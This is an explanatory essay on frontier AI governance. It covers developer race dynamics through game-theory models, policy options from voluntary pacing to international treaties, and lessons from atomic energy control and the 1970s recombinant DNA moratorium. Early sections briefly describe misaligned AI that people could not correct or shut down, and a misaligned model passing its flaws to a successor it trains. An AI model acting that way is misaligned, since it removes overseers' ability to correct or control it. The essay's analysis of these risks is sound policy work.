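# Government and industry control of frontier AI: slowing down, racing, and what could bring public oversight

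## Why no developer wants to slow down alone

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and the companies that build them. The four leading developers in 2026 are Anthropic (which makes the Claude models), OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI). Within nine hours on September 12, 2026, leaders of all four endorsed a slower pace of development, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026). In theory, any of them could have slowed down that same day, but *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (Huamani and Chan, 2026) points out that their proposals depend on rivals joining in and, to a degree, on government rules.

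A slowdown is any deliberate reduction in how fast AI capabilities advance. A pause is the extreme case, a complete but temporary stop to some kind of AI development. Pacing, the term used in 2026, means slowing development without stopping it, so that safety work can keep up. The opposing pressure is the race dynamic, in which each developer speeds up or cuts safety work because it expects its rivals to do so.

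One worry behind the calls for a slowdown is misalignment, a difference between what an AI system pursues and what its developers intended. Misalignment is a nuisance in a weak system, but in a very capable one it could leave people unable to correct the system or switch it off. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), the technical governance team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit in Berkeley, regards loss of control as the default outcome if anyone soon builds AI that far surpasses humans, and judges that human extinction would probably follow. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, rejects the idea of fixed odds. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he argues that whether people lose control of a model depends on how carefully its developers train it, how well they can look inside it, and whether they are willing or required to hold it back,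 so haste is bad on his view too.

The other worry is recursive self-improvement, the use of AI models to build better AI models, which then do the same. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, reported that Claude was writing more than 80 percent of the code merged into the company's codebase. On a recurring test in which a model rewrites a small AI system's training code to make it run faster, the average speedup rose from about threefold in May 2025 to about 52-fold in April 2026. People still chose which problems to work on, and Anthropic stressed that full self-improvement had not arrived and might not. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported that Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark put the chance of a model fully training its successor by the end of 2028 above 60 percent. Critics were unconvinced, according to Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon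 start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*. In September, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI's growing ability to build its successors had sped up progress drastically since the summer. The two worries are also linked, because a slightly misaligned model may pass the fault on to the model it trains.

### The race as a game

Suppose two developers, A and B, each choose once between slowing and racing. The payoffs below are invented. Higher numbers are better, and A's payoff is listed first.

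| | B slows | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A slows** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A races** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B slows, A gets 3 by slowing and 4 by racing. If B races, A gets 0 by slowing and 1 by racing. So A should race whatever B does, and since the table is symmetric, so should B. They end with 1 each when they could have had 3 each. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* applied the name to the developers in July 2026, after more than a thousand of their employees had signed a statement about the pressure not to slow down unilaterally. The argument so far depends only on the ranking of the outcomes, not on the exact numbers. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) makes this point about a similar table, which it sets out in order to criticize.

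The 4 in the table reflects the time that careful work takes. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) says that building very capable AI without regard for safety is faster and easier than building it safely. The 0 reflects Anthropic's argument that a pause by a single lab would change who the front-runner is and accomplish little else.

Some people question whether the companies sincerely want a joint slowdown. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, observes that Anthropic was winning the race, and preparing a share offering, when its chief executive called for everyone to slow down. David Sacks, a former Trump official, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. The game can't settle the question, because a developer that truly wants a joint slowdown will race, and so will one that only likes to be heard asking for it.

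Now suppose an authority imposes a penalty of 2 on a developer that races, with probability q, so the average penalty for racing is 2q. If the developer's rival slows, racing yields 4 − 2q and slowing yields 3. If the rival races, racing yields 1 − 2q and slowing yields 0. In both cases, slowing is the better choice when 2q is greater than 1, or when q exceeds one half.

A developer gains 1 by racing in either column, so a penalty of size F, enforced with probability q, works once q exceeds 1/F. A penalty of 4 needs only a bit more than a one-in-four chance of enforcement, while a penalty below 1 fails even if the authority catches every offender. Verification, which means checking that a company or country is keeping an agreement, raises q, but it is hard because, as Anthropic concedes, training runs are far easier to conceal than missile silos. Penalties other than fines can also work.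 *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) points out that liability for harm also lowers the expected value of skimping on safety, and that in a repeated game the threat of retaliation can have a similar effect.

There is another way out, because the payoff of 4 for racing alone assumes that the winner controls what it has built. If there is an even chance that it loses control, and losing control is worth 0 to it, racing alone is worth 2 on average. Without the penalty, A then does better by slowing if B slows (3 rather than 2) and by racing if B races (1 rather than 0). Each developer now wants to do whatever the other does. Both slowing and both racing are therefore stable outcomes, meaning that neither developer can do better by changing course alone.

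This is a stag hunt, also known as a trust dilemma. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2025) argues that a stag hunt describes a race between states to superintelligence better than the prisoner's dilemma does, because even a 10 percent chance of losing control can make each side prefer a joint halt to any other outcome.

In this version, A needs confidence that B will slow down. Suppose A thinks B will slow with probability p. Slowing is then worth 3p to A, and racing is worth 2p + (1 − p), or 1 + p, so slowing is better when p exceeds one half. Inspection, or an outside assessor working in the rival's offices, can raise p above one half. Mutual assurance then makes slowing the better choice, as the penalty did before. Talk can help too. John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, said he signed the employees' statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), because it helps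 establish common knowledge that coordination may be needed. In the prisoner's dilemma, such knowledge would not change A's choice, because racing has the higher payoff whatever B intends.

The result therefore depends heavily on whether developers and governments believe that the winner may lose control, and one sceptic is enough to prevent the better outcome. If B thinks control is easy, B's payoff for racing alone is still 4, so B will race, and A does best to race too, however worried it is. Beliefs about the rival matter as much. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* quotes a warning by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang that officials might tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control if the alternative was to lag behind an adversary.

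### More teams, and what they know of each other

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the best-known model of a race with more than two developers. In the model, n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and µ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). The team with the highest c − s wins, so more caution makes a team less likely to win. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. Each team values its own success at 1, a rival's success at 1 − e, and a disaster at 0, where e is the level of enmity between teams. When e = 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

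When no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, every team settles on s = µ/(en), or on full safety if that figure is above 1. Cutting safety a little raises a team's chance of winning by the same amount however many rivals it has. But the added danger only hurts the team if it wins, and with n equal teams that happens one time in n, so each team loses less by being careless as the number of teams grows.

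Knowledge makes things worse in a different way. If all capabilities are public, the strongest team always wins, and it takes only as much care as its lead allows: its safety level is its lead over the second team divided by e. With e = 1 and a lead of 0.3, the winner runs a 70 percent risk of disaster. Putting µ = 2 and e = 1 into the formulas gives these overall probabilities of disaster:

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
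|---|---|---|
| No one's capability | 0% | 60.0% |
| Only its own capability | 33.3% | 66.7% |
| Everyone's capability | 41.7% | 67.2% |

Here both more teams and more knowledge raise the danger. Knowledge matters most with two teams, where it raises the risk from zero to over 40 percent. With five teams, the risk is already 60 percent without any knowledge, and full knowledge adds only about seven points. Neither pattern always holds. Armstrong and colleagues find that public knowledge can be safer than private knowledge when enmity is low and capability matters little. When capability matters a lot and each team knows only its own capability, more teams reduce the danger, because a weak and desperate team seldom wins.

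Some of the model's many omissions change its answer. For example, it excludes the possibility that a disaster is worse than a rival's victory by more than the value of winning. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) includes this possibility for two states that either pause work on superintelligence or race with a 15 percent risk of catastrophe. If the rivals are equal, the winner takes all and there is little doubt about the technology, the paper's formulas imply that each state prefers to pause alongside the other once the harm from a catastrophe exceeds about 1.6 times the value of winning. Each prefers to pause even against a racing rival only when the harm exceeds about 8.9 times that value. Between those thresholds, the states face a trust dilemma, in which each prefers to pause only if the other does. The 15 percent figure is a reading of expert surveys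 that the paper describes as highly uncertain.

Armstrong's teams also choose once and never react. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can adjust their speed at every moment while safety research advances at a steady rate. If the more advanced firm gets ahead of safety, both firms risk a disaster that would end their profits. Of the two patterns, racing and pacing, only racing is stable when that risk is low, only pacing is stable when it is high, and both are possible in between. In one example from this middle range, a firm with a small lead faces a rival that will race no matter what. The leader earns 0.3396 per unit of its initial profit if it slows until the rival catches up, and 0.3448 if it races at once. The difference is under 2 percent, but a profit-maximizing firm would still race.

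The two models reach opposite conclusions about whether developers are more likely to hold back when they can see each other's progress. Fudenberg and Koh find that hidden progress makes pacing harder to sustain, because a firm that sprints in secret can build a lasting lead before its rival responds. In the other model, knowing that a rival is close tempts a team to race. The results are compatible because the second model gives rivals no chance to respond, whereas in Fudenberg and Koh's model the prospect of a response deters a firm from sprinting in the open. Transparency probably does the most good where firms already have some understanding about pacing.

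*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), like most of these models, also simplifies the race to two identical players, while the real one includes many companies and several states. Roussel and colleagues add that a state is not a single actor, since a president facing an election may want something the country as a whole does not, and that a loser may keep building after the race is supposedly over. The models are useful for showing which facts matter, but not for forecasting.

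### What a government can do

A government can change the payoffs, and its options differ in how much of the decision they leave to the company. The weakest is a voluntary commitment, a public promise that a company can drop without legal penalty, so it helps mainly where assurance is enough. In September, for example, Amodei committed Anthropic to embedded evaluators, outside assessors who work inside a company with access close to an employee's. Self-regulation, in which an industry sets and enforces rules on its own members, is firmer. Public oversight is stronger still, because a company cannot simply decline a public authority's rules or supervision.

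In pre-release review, government staff test a model before the public can use it. Voluntary review mostly provides information. It also comes late for recursive self-improvement, because a developer can use a model internally to build the next one long before releasing anything.

Licensing goes further by requiring a company to get permission to train or release a model, which the regulator can refuse. In June 2026, Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposed a similar system of mandatory testing in which the government could block a release. A refused license is the penalty from the game above, and how strongly it deters companies depends on how likely the regulator is to notice a violation.

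Under joint control, government officials and company leaders share decisions about developing or releasing AI, while under public ownership the state runs the project itself. Public ownership can end a race between domestic companies but leave the race between countries in place, or make it worse. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024), which draws on role-playing exercises, describes races between companies, between companies with state backing, and directly between states. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's team rates the risk of misuse under a US national project as low, because fewer people would have access to the technology, but the risks of war and loss of control as high.

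An international agreement is the only option on this list that covers foreign rivals, so it alone addresses the objection that China would not stop. The institute's team favors an agreement that creates a shared ability to halt dangerous development, but admits that it would be difficult to implement and would delay AI's benefits. Its place at the top of the list is a little misleading, because a treaty without verification may bind a company less than an ordinary license does, and a serious treaty would need domestic licensing or something like it.

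Many people in this debate believe that governments seldom take the stronger steps because of arguments alone, and they expect an accident to come first. A focusing event is a sudden, visible harm that puts a problem on the political agenda. In AI, people also use the term "warning shot" for an incident serious enough to alarm people but not to cause irreversible catastrophe.

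## Atomic energy after 1945: state monopoly and a failed international plan

The United States government owned atomic technology before the public had heard of it. The deliberate atomic bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki in August 1945, rather than an accident, made its control a political issue. Within a year, Congress had extended the government's wartime monopoly into peacetime, and American diplomats had offered to hand most of it to an international body. The monopoly lasted until 1954, but the international plan had failed by early 1947. People who want governments to control AI still use both as models.

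### Government plants, private operators

The Manhattan Project, the wartime program that built the atomic bomb, relied on companies and universities more than its reputation suggests. They did much of the work of designing and running the plants, which the Army owned and paid for.

The largest construction job went to the chemical company DuPont. In the autumn of 1942 General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, asked it to build and operate everything needed to make plutonium. According to the Department of Energy's *DuPont Company*, the firm's engineers reviewed the research for a week and found that regular production by 1945 was possible only if every favorable assumption held. DuPont accepted anyway. Because critics had called it a merchant of death after the First World War, it refused any profit and took a fee of one dollar. The government got all the patents and covered all losses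 and liabilities. In exchange, DuPont insisted on complete control of the work, and the Chicago scientists behind the research took a subordinate role.

This bargain was easy to strike because DuPont wanted neither the profits nor the business. The company asked for a replacement in September 1945, a month after the bombings, and turned down a plea from the secretary of war to stay at Hanford, the plutonium site in Washington State, beyond October 1946. In 1950 it agreed to build new reactors in South Carolina, but only if it had full responsibility for them and received a letter from President Truman confirming that they mattered to national security. AI developers own and sell their technology, so anyone proposing a Manhattan Project for AI has to deal with companies that have much more to lose.

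### Soldiers or civilians

After the war, the main dispute was over which officials would hold the monopoly. The May-Johnson bill of October 1945 proposed a commission with sweeping powers. Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project* records that Groves and the science administrators Vannevar Bush and James Conant defended those powers in Congress, arguing that only government control could prevent misuse. The physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had led the Los Alamos bomb laboratory, accepted the bill with some misgivings. According to a history from Y-12, a weapons plant at Oak Ridge, many scientists there and at Chicago objected that the bill kept research under military control, and they wanted to exchange findings freely again.

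Truman withdrew his support, and in December Senator Brien McMahon introduced a substitute bill. According to Atomic Archive, Groves opposed it because of its weak security provisions, the small role it gave the military, and its requirement that commissioners work full-time, which he thought would deter the most eminent candidates.

McMahon's bill became the *Atomic Energy Act of 1946*, which Truman signed on August 1. It created the Atomic Energy Commission, with five members whom the president appointed and the Senate confirmed. The commission became the sole owner of all plants that produced fissionable material, such as plutonium and enriched uranium, except for research facilities too small to produce enough for a bomb within a reasonable time. It also took title to all such material and compensated the previous owners. Companies could still mine uranium, but they needed a license to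 transfer what they had mined. Contractors could run the commission's plants, as DuPont had, under frequent inspection.

If the military's liaison committee objected to something the commission did, the secretary of war or of the navy could take the matter to the president, whose decision was final. Civilian control therefore ultimately meant control by the president. *US Atomic Energy Act of 1946*, on the website The President and the Bomb, adds that starting with the Eisenhower administration, the armed forces obtained custody of nearly every American nuclear weapon, though they still needed presidential authority to use one.

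The domestic fight also hurt the effort to reach an international agreement. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021), the most detailed study of this period written with AI in mind, finds that scientists who were busy lobbying over the bill had less time to think about such an agreement. Zaidi and Dafoe also suspect that the fight made international control more partisan.

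### International ownership of the dangerous steps

In January 1946 Secretary of State James Byrnes asked a committee under his deputy, Dean Acheson, to work out an American position on international control. The committee turned to five consultants led by David Lilienthal, who ran the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal power agency. Oppenheimer was their physicist and the main source of their ideas. They wrote *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (1946), usually called the Acheson–Lilienthal report.

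The consultants thought inspection alone would not be enough. If every country could run its own uranium mines and plutonium plants, inspectors would have to work out whether each lawful plant was hiding illegal work. The consultants therefore wanted a new United Nations body, the Atomic Development Authority, to own the mines and carry out every "dangerous" activity, meaning any with a military application. Countries could keep research and power plants under license. Any plutonium plant run by anyone but the Authority would break the rules, so inspectors would only have to find it.

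The Authority would also do its own research on atomic explosives. It would spread its plants over many countries, so that if the arrangement collapsed, no single country would hold them all. But Bernard Baruch, who later presented the American proposal, warned that a country that seized a plant on its own soil might have a bomb within 12 months, while starting from nothing could take several years.

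The weakest part was the technical proposal to "denature" reactor fuel by mixing in another isotope, a variant of the same element, which the consultants hoped would spoil the fuel for bombs but not for power. They admitted that a country with enough skill could undo this. Groves and scientists outside the group attacked the idea soon after the report came out, and Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that later experience has not supported it. Without denaturing, civilian power plants hold material that could be used in weapons, and it is much harder to distinguish safe activities from dangerous ones.

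The Acheson–Lilienthal report is frank that the plan would speed up the end of the American monopoly, but describes that end as inevitable. The consultants deliberately left out punishment for violations because, according to the Department of Energy's *Negotiating International Control*, they did not want to propose terms that suggested mistrust of the Soviet Union.

### Baruch's version

Truman chose Baruch, a 75-year-old financier whom Congress trusted, to present the plan. Baruch did not want to be a "messenger boy" for other people's ideas. He kept the Authority but left more of the mining and refining to private industry, and he made punishment central to the plan. *The Baruch Plan* (1946), his speech to the United Nations Atomic Energy Commission on June 14, listed punishable violations such as possessing a bomb, separating bomb material, seizing one of the Authority's plants and running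 a dangerous project without a license. He wanted penalties to be immediate and certain, with no country able to veto them.

The order of events was roughly this:

1. Countries agree on a charter that defines the Authority's powers and the stages of the transition.
2. The Authority surveys the world's uranium and thorium.
3. Stage by stage, countries hand over their dangerous activities, and the United States shares more of what it knows.
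4. Once the control system works and the punishments are in place, the United States stops making bombs, disposes of the ones it has as the treaty provides, and leaves the Authority with the full know-how.

The veto mattered to Baruch because under the United Nations Charter any of the five great powers could block its own punishment. In the race game, that sets q, the chance of enforcement, at zero for the countries most able to build bombs. His critics, who included Acheson, replied that abolishing the veto would hardly raise q, because the only real penalty for a great power that broke the treaty was war, and the other countries could go to war without a vote. The critics were probably right. Time's *Faces to the Sun* reported that delegates who had received the speech warmly were calling the veto clause unrealistic in private. But Baruch had told the public how much the veto mattered,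 which left him little room to drop his demand to abolish it.

The order of the steps was a more serious problem. The survey came early, so the Soviet Union would have revealed its uranium and facilities while the United States still had its bombs and could walk away. Zaidi and Dafoe call this a hidden American veto. Henry Wallace, Truman's secretary of commerce, complained that the Soviets held only two cards, the secrecy of their research and of their uranium, and that the plan required them to show both before the United States decided whether to keep playing.

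Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, proposed the reverse sequence five days later. Countries would first ban atomic weapons and destroy all existing ones within three months of the treaty taking effect. Compliance checks would follow. Each country would punish violations under its own laws, and the veto would stay. The United States was demobilizing its army and relied on the bomb to deter Soviet forces in Europe, so it found this sequence as unacceptable as Moscow found Baruch's.

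### The vote, and why the plan failed

The Soviet position shifted a little that autumn. Historian David Holloway's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, published by the Wilson Center, uses Stalin's papers to show that Foreign Minister Vyacheslav Molotov asked in November to add permanent international inspection to the Soviet proposal, and that Stalin agreed. However, the inspectors would have worked within the Security Council system, where Moscow had a veto.

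On December 30, 1946, the United Nations commission voted to send its report to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union could block it. Ten members voted in favor and the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, according to a cable that the Australian delegation to the United Nations (1946) sent home that evening. Gromyko had objected that the report effectively rewrote the Charter and that a ban on the weapons should come first. Token debate continued into 1948, and in August 1949 the Soviet Union tested its own bomb.

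One explanation for the plan's failure is that Stalin wanted a bomb and no treaty would have stopped him. He had started a crash program in August 1945, ten months before Baruch presented the plan. In October 1946 a Soviet diplomat told one of Baruch's aides that the Soviet Union wanted to pursue its policies without outside control. Forty years later Gromyko said he was certain that Stalin would not have given up his bomb, and that Stalin understood Truman would not give up his either.

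Others blame the American terms. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), a review of what scholars have taken from the nuclear case, cites Boudreaux and colleagues, who conclude that Moscow saw the plan as an attempt to cement American dominance. Washington was not eager for a deal either. Zaidi and Dafoe judge that by mid-1946 the administration had given up hope and, like Moscow, was negotiating for propaganda. Many American officials thought they would keep their lead for years, and Groves compared American industry to an automobile and Soviet industry to an oxcart.

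A third kind of explanation applies even if both governments were sincere. Inspection thorough enough to reassure the Americans would also have shown them where the Soviet facilities were, which they could then have bombed. Zaidi and Dafoe doubt that any scheme could have given one side enough information without seeming to threaten the other side's survival.

They conclude that any one of several causes was enough to defeat the plan, and that better diplomacy alone would probably not have saved it. Success might have required Stalin's death in 1945, or two countries with roughly equal forces. This seems right, but it makes the failure a poor guide for AI negotiations. If a fairer order of steps would have failed too, the episode can't show how much fairness matters. It does fit the race models' result that reassurance only helps players who would prefer a joint halt. It is doubtful that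 either government preferred one, since Stalin apparently did not fear an arms race and many in Washington expected to win it.

The failure also made some people more hawkish. In 1949 the military analyst George Eliot wanted to give Moscow an ultimatum to accept the Baruch Plan or lose its atomic facilities to American bombs. Several generals favored preventive war, and even the philosopher Bertrand Russell called for the United States to threaten it. The government never tried preventive war. The public was tired of war, the Army had shrunk, planners did not know where the targets were, and the United States had only 13 bombs at the end of 1947. Still, anyone who proposes a worldwide monopoly on a technology has to decide what happens to a country that refuses to join.

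### What replaced the monopoly

The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 let private companies own and run reactors under a license from the commission. The commission now had to build up a new industry and police it at the same time, and each license it refused or delayed on safety grounds set back its own program. This conflict had its origins in 1946, when Congress listed both government control and the widest possible use of atomic energy among its aims. It was easier to manage when the government owned everything and had no companies to please.

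During the 1960s a growing number of critics said the commission's rules, including those on radiation protection, were too lax. In 1974 Congress split the commission, giving licensing and safety to the new Nuclear Regulatory Commission and research, promotion and weapons work to another agency. The new regulator's hardest early test was the Three Mile Island accident in 1979. Any government that licenses AI developers while relying on them to stay ahead of China would have the same conflict of interest. Splitting an agency would not remove it, because the government itself would still have both aims.

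The International Atomic Energy Agency opened in 1957, five years after the United Nations dissolved its own atomic commission. Its inspectors check that material a country has declared for civilian use stays in civilian use, but the agency owns no mines or bomb plants. Like the old American commission, it also promotes nuclear technology. Signore Galilei's *The failed plan to centralize the world's nukes* (2026) describes the agency as one of several partial measures, and suggests that partial, targeted enforcement may be more feasible for AI than one powerful monopoly. That may be right, but the partial measures came late. American and Soviet arsenals grew from fewer than 20 bombs in 1947 to more than 10,000 by 1959, and Britain, France and China had all tested bombs by 1964.

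### How far the analogy with AI holds

Zaidi and Dafoe find it remarkable that the talks got as far as they did, with influential people in the only country with the bomb seriously considering giving it up. They conclude that radical proposals can become official policy when a technology is spectacularly disruptive and politics is already in crisis. This has encouraged some researchers, and the 2025 review mentions a proposal by Emery-Xu and colleagues that revives the idea of international control.

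However, Baruch's team backed only a deal that required no substantial American concessions, and gave up on international control once that deal failed. The AI executives who endorsed a slowdown in September 2026 also did so conditionally, which is a reason for caution about their support. Secrecy also led one group of American war planners to assume in January 1946 that the air force had 196 atomic bombs, when the whole country had about seven. Officials could make similar mistakes about AI if companies keep their best models to themselves.

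Zaidi and Dafoe stress that these lessons come from a single case, and they list many ways in which AI is different. The most obvious is ownership. In 1946 there was almost nothing to nationalize, because the government had paid for the plants and held the patents. The compensation clause in the 1946 Act can't have cost much after a secret wartime program. But private companies own the AI models, and Zaidi and Dafoe expect these companies to keep advancing the science whatever governments do.

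Atomic material is also much easier to count. A bomb needs plutonium or enriched uranium, which start as ore and pass through enormous plants. The construction camp at Hanford had room for 51,000 people. An authority can therefore keep accounts starting at the mine, although this is not foolproof. Groves wrongly assumed that the Soviets lacked good enough uranium. An AI model is a file, and a thief can copy it while leaving the original intact. The closest equivalent to uranium is computing hardware, but inspectors of AI laboratories would need to know what the chips were doing as well as how many there were.

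Atomic energy and AI also differ in their civilian value. Congress declared in 1946 that no one could yet determine what atomic energy would do for civilian life, so a monopoly disrupted very little. AI is already a major commercial technology. Its dangerous and useful sides are also harder to separate than those of a plutonium plant, because the coding skill that customers pay for also helps a model build its successor. The consultants of 1946 relied on denaturing to separate the two sides of atomic energy, and it didn't work.

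Rivals can copy AI faster than they could copy the atomic bomb. Bush and Conant predicted in September 1944 that other countries could catch up with the United States within four years, and the Soviets tested their first bomb just under five years later. Spies such as Klaus Fuchs helped them, as did an official American history of the project, which the Soviet secret police translated and printed in 30,000 copies. But the Soviets still had to build reactors and separation plants, whereas someone who steals a finished AI model needs only enough computers to run it. The owner of an AI monopoly would probably have much less time to negotiate than the Americans had.

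The problem of who goes first carries over to AI better, because it has little to do with physics. A leading country or company that asks its rivals to open their laboratories before it stops its own work is repeating Baruch's offer, and should expect them to refuse as the Soviet Union did.

Governments acted on atomic energy after the bomb had worked as its makers intended, not after an accident. Hiroshima focused governments' attention on the danger, and Zaidi and Dafoe think AI may not cause such visible harm before governments have to decide what to do about it. The bomb's use made people afraid, but it also led the Soviet Union to speed up its program and Britain to restart its own. An impressive military use of AI could easily make rivals hurry too, whereas a serious accident might discourage them.

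## Recombinant DNA in the 1970s: restraint before any accident

Governments took control of atomic energy after people had seen how destructive the bomb was. In 1974 molecular biologists voluntarily paused some of their recombinant DNA experiments, although this kind of work had not yet harmed anyone. Federal rules followed in 1976, so regulation can come before a disaster.

### What scientists feared

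Recombinant DNA is DNA that scientists make by joining pieces from different sources in a test tube. Talbot (1983), in *Development of the National Institutes of Health Guidelines for Recombinant DNA Research*, describes the usual method, which uses plasmids, small loops of DNA found in bacteria. A researcher extracts plasmids, cuts them open with an enzyme, and mixes them with cut DNA from another cell, such as a frog's. Some of the plasmids take up a piece of frog DNA. The researcher puts these back into bacteria, which copy the frog DNA every time they divide. The foreign piece is less than a thousandth of the bacterium's DNA, so the result is still a bacterium. The worry was that even a single added gene might do harm if it made a toxin or helped to cause cancer.

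Most laboratories worked with the bacterium *E. coli*. Strains of it live in the human gut, where they can pass DNA to other bacteria, including some that cause disease. In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, was preparing to combine bacterial genes with SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumors in hamsters. *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (Fredrickson, 1991) reports that he also planned to put the hybrid into *E. coli*. Robert Pollack, a microbiologist at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory in New York, telephoned Berg to object and later called the situation a "pre-Hiroshima condition". Berg postponed putting the hybrid into *E. coli*.

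SV40 had already reached the public once, in contaminated batches of early polio vaccine. Millions of people had received them, but by 1973 scientists had found no change in cancer rates and knew of no victims.

### A pause of seven months

The wider alarm began at a conference in New Hampshire in June 1973, where Herbert Boyer described an enzyme that made splicing DNA much easier. The participants voted to ask the National Academy of Sciences for advice. The meeting's chairs warned in their letter that scientists might eventually create new kinds of viruses with unpredictable effects (Singer and Soll, 1973). The academy turned to Berg, who met six colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) for a day in April 1974. Berg recalled that one of them, Norton Zinder, said that if they had any guts they would tell people not to do these experiments.

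In July 1974, Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1974), in *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, asked scientists throughout the world to put off two kinds of experiment. One would give bacteria toxin genes or antibiotic resistance that they did not already have. The other would join DNA from animal viruses, including those that cause cancer, to plasmids or other DNA that copies itself. The letter's eleven signatories asked only for care in most other work with animal DNA. They conceded that the risk was "potential rather than demonstrated" and that some worthwhile research might suffer. They also asked for an international meeting early the next year, so everyone knew roughly when the question would come up again. Time's *Doomsday* found no precedent for the request since 1939, when a few physicists asked colleagues to stop publishing atomic data that Germany could use.

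Some scientists thought the letter pompous, while others wanted tighter limits. Roy Curtiss of the University of Alabama stopped experiments he had already begun and sent colleagues a 16-page memorandum arguing for them. The National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* reports that scientists universally observed the moratorium, though the letter set up no inspections to confirm this.

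The international meeting took place in February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference center on the California coast. Berg invited about 90 Americans and 60 scientists from 12 other countries. The scientists had stopped the very experiments most likely to show whether the danger was real. James Watson, who had signed the letter, now wanted the moratorium to end without the detailed restrictions that one working group proposed.

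Biological containment, promoted by the British-based biologist Sydney Brenner, made a compromise possible. Researchers would use bacteria and plasmids too weak to survive outside the laboratory, so that an escape would be less dangerous. Fear of outside control also helped. On the third evening, a panel of lawyers described how courts might hold scientists liable for injuries and how regulators might step in. Fredrickson thinks this strengthened the scientists' resolve to reach their own agreement. The next morning they declared the pause over, provided that researchers took safeguards. Only about four people voted against the final statement, including Watson and Stanley Cohen, who complained that he had not seen its wording.

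Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1975), in *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules*, sorted experiments into four levels of risk and said a few, such as cloning toxin genes, should not be done. They wanted safeguards to be strictest at the start and to change as scientists learned more.

### The 1976 guidelines

The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the federal agency that paid for most of this research, adopted the provisional statement as interim rules the day after the conference. A committee of scientists then spent most of a year turning it into detailed guidelines. Donald Fredrickson, NIH's director, upset many of them by insisting on a public hearing before he issued the guidelines. In *A History of the Recombinant DNA Guidelines in the United States*, written about 1979, he recalls that by the spring of 1976 scientists were becoming less willing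 to follow the Asilomar agreements, and local opponents were threatening bans. The voluntary restraint may therefore have been close to ending when he issued the guidelines on June 23. They were stricter than the Asilomar statement, according to NIH's announcement (1976).

Singer (1977), in *A Summary of the National Institutes of Health (USA) Guidelines*, describes how they worked. Physical containment ran from P1, ordinary good practice in a microbiology laboratory, to P4, an isolated facility of the kind that scientists use for the most dangerous germs. Biological containment ran from EK1, the standard laboratory strain of *E. coli*, called K-12, to EK3. At EK2, scientists had to weaken the bacteria so that only about one in 100 million would survive outside the laboratory. EK3 also required tests in animals. Each experiment needed a level of both kinds. These are some of the requirements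 for putting a mixture of DNA fragments into *E. coli*:

| Source of the DNA | Required containment |
|---|---|
| Harmless bacteria that already swap genes with *E. coli* | P1 and EK1 |
| Most plants | P2 and EK1 |
| Birds | P3 and EK2 |
| Monkeys, apes and humans | P4 and EK2, or P3 and EK3 |

Primate DNA ranked highest because it was the most likely to carry viruses or genes that would affect people. By January 1977 nobody had submitted an EK3 system for approval, so this work could go ahead only in the few P4 laboratories. The guidelines also banned some experiments, including any that used DNA from the more dangerous pathogens or released altered organisms into the environment.

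Scientists applying for a grant had to estimate the hazard of their experiment and describe the containment. A committee at their university certified the facilities. NIH's scientific review panels then reviewed the hazard estimate and the containment, and the agency could withhold money from anyone who did not comply. Other federal agencies soon applied the same rules to the research they funded.

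NIH could enforce its guidelines only by attaching conditions to its funding. It was not a regulator, so it could not penalize a company that took no federal money. In 1977 a committee of federal agencies concluded that only a new law could bring all research under the guidelines. After Congress failed to pass one, NIH created a voluntary scheme in January 1980 under which companies could register their experiments and ask for advice. Johnson (1982), in *The NIH Recombinant DNA Guidelines*, reports that most of industry had chosen to comply.

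### Cambridge, Congress and the retreat from strict rules

The public argument that the scientists had hoped to avoid began that summer in Cambridge, Massachusetts. The city council called for a six-month moratorium on all P3 and P4 research at Harvard and MIT while a citizens' board studied the question. The board included a nurse, a social worker and a former mayor who owned a heating oil business, and none of its members had known anything about recombinant DNA. They heard more than 75 hours of testimony and recommended in January 1977 that the research continue under the NIH guidelines with a few extra restrictions, which the council accepted. Their conclusion was close to the experts', which is good evidence that laypeople can handle such questions. Several other towns, as well as New York State and Maryland, gave the guidelines legal force.

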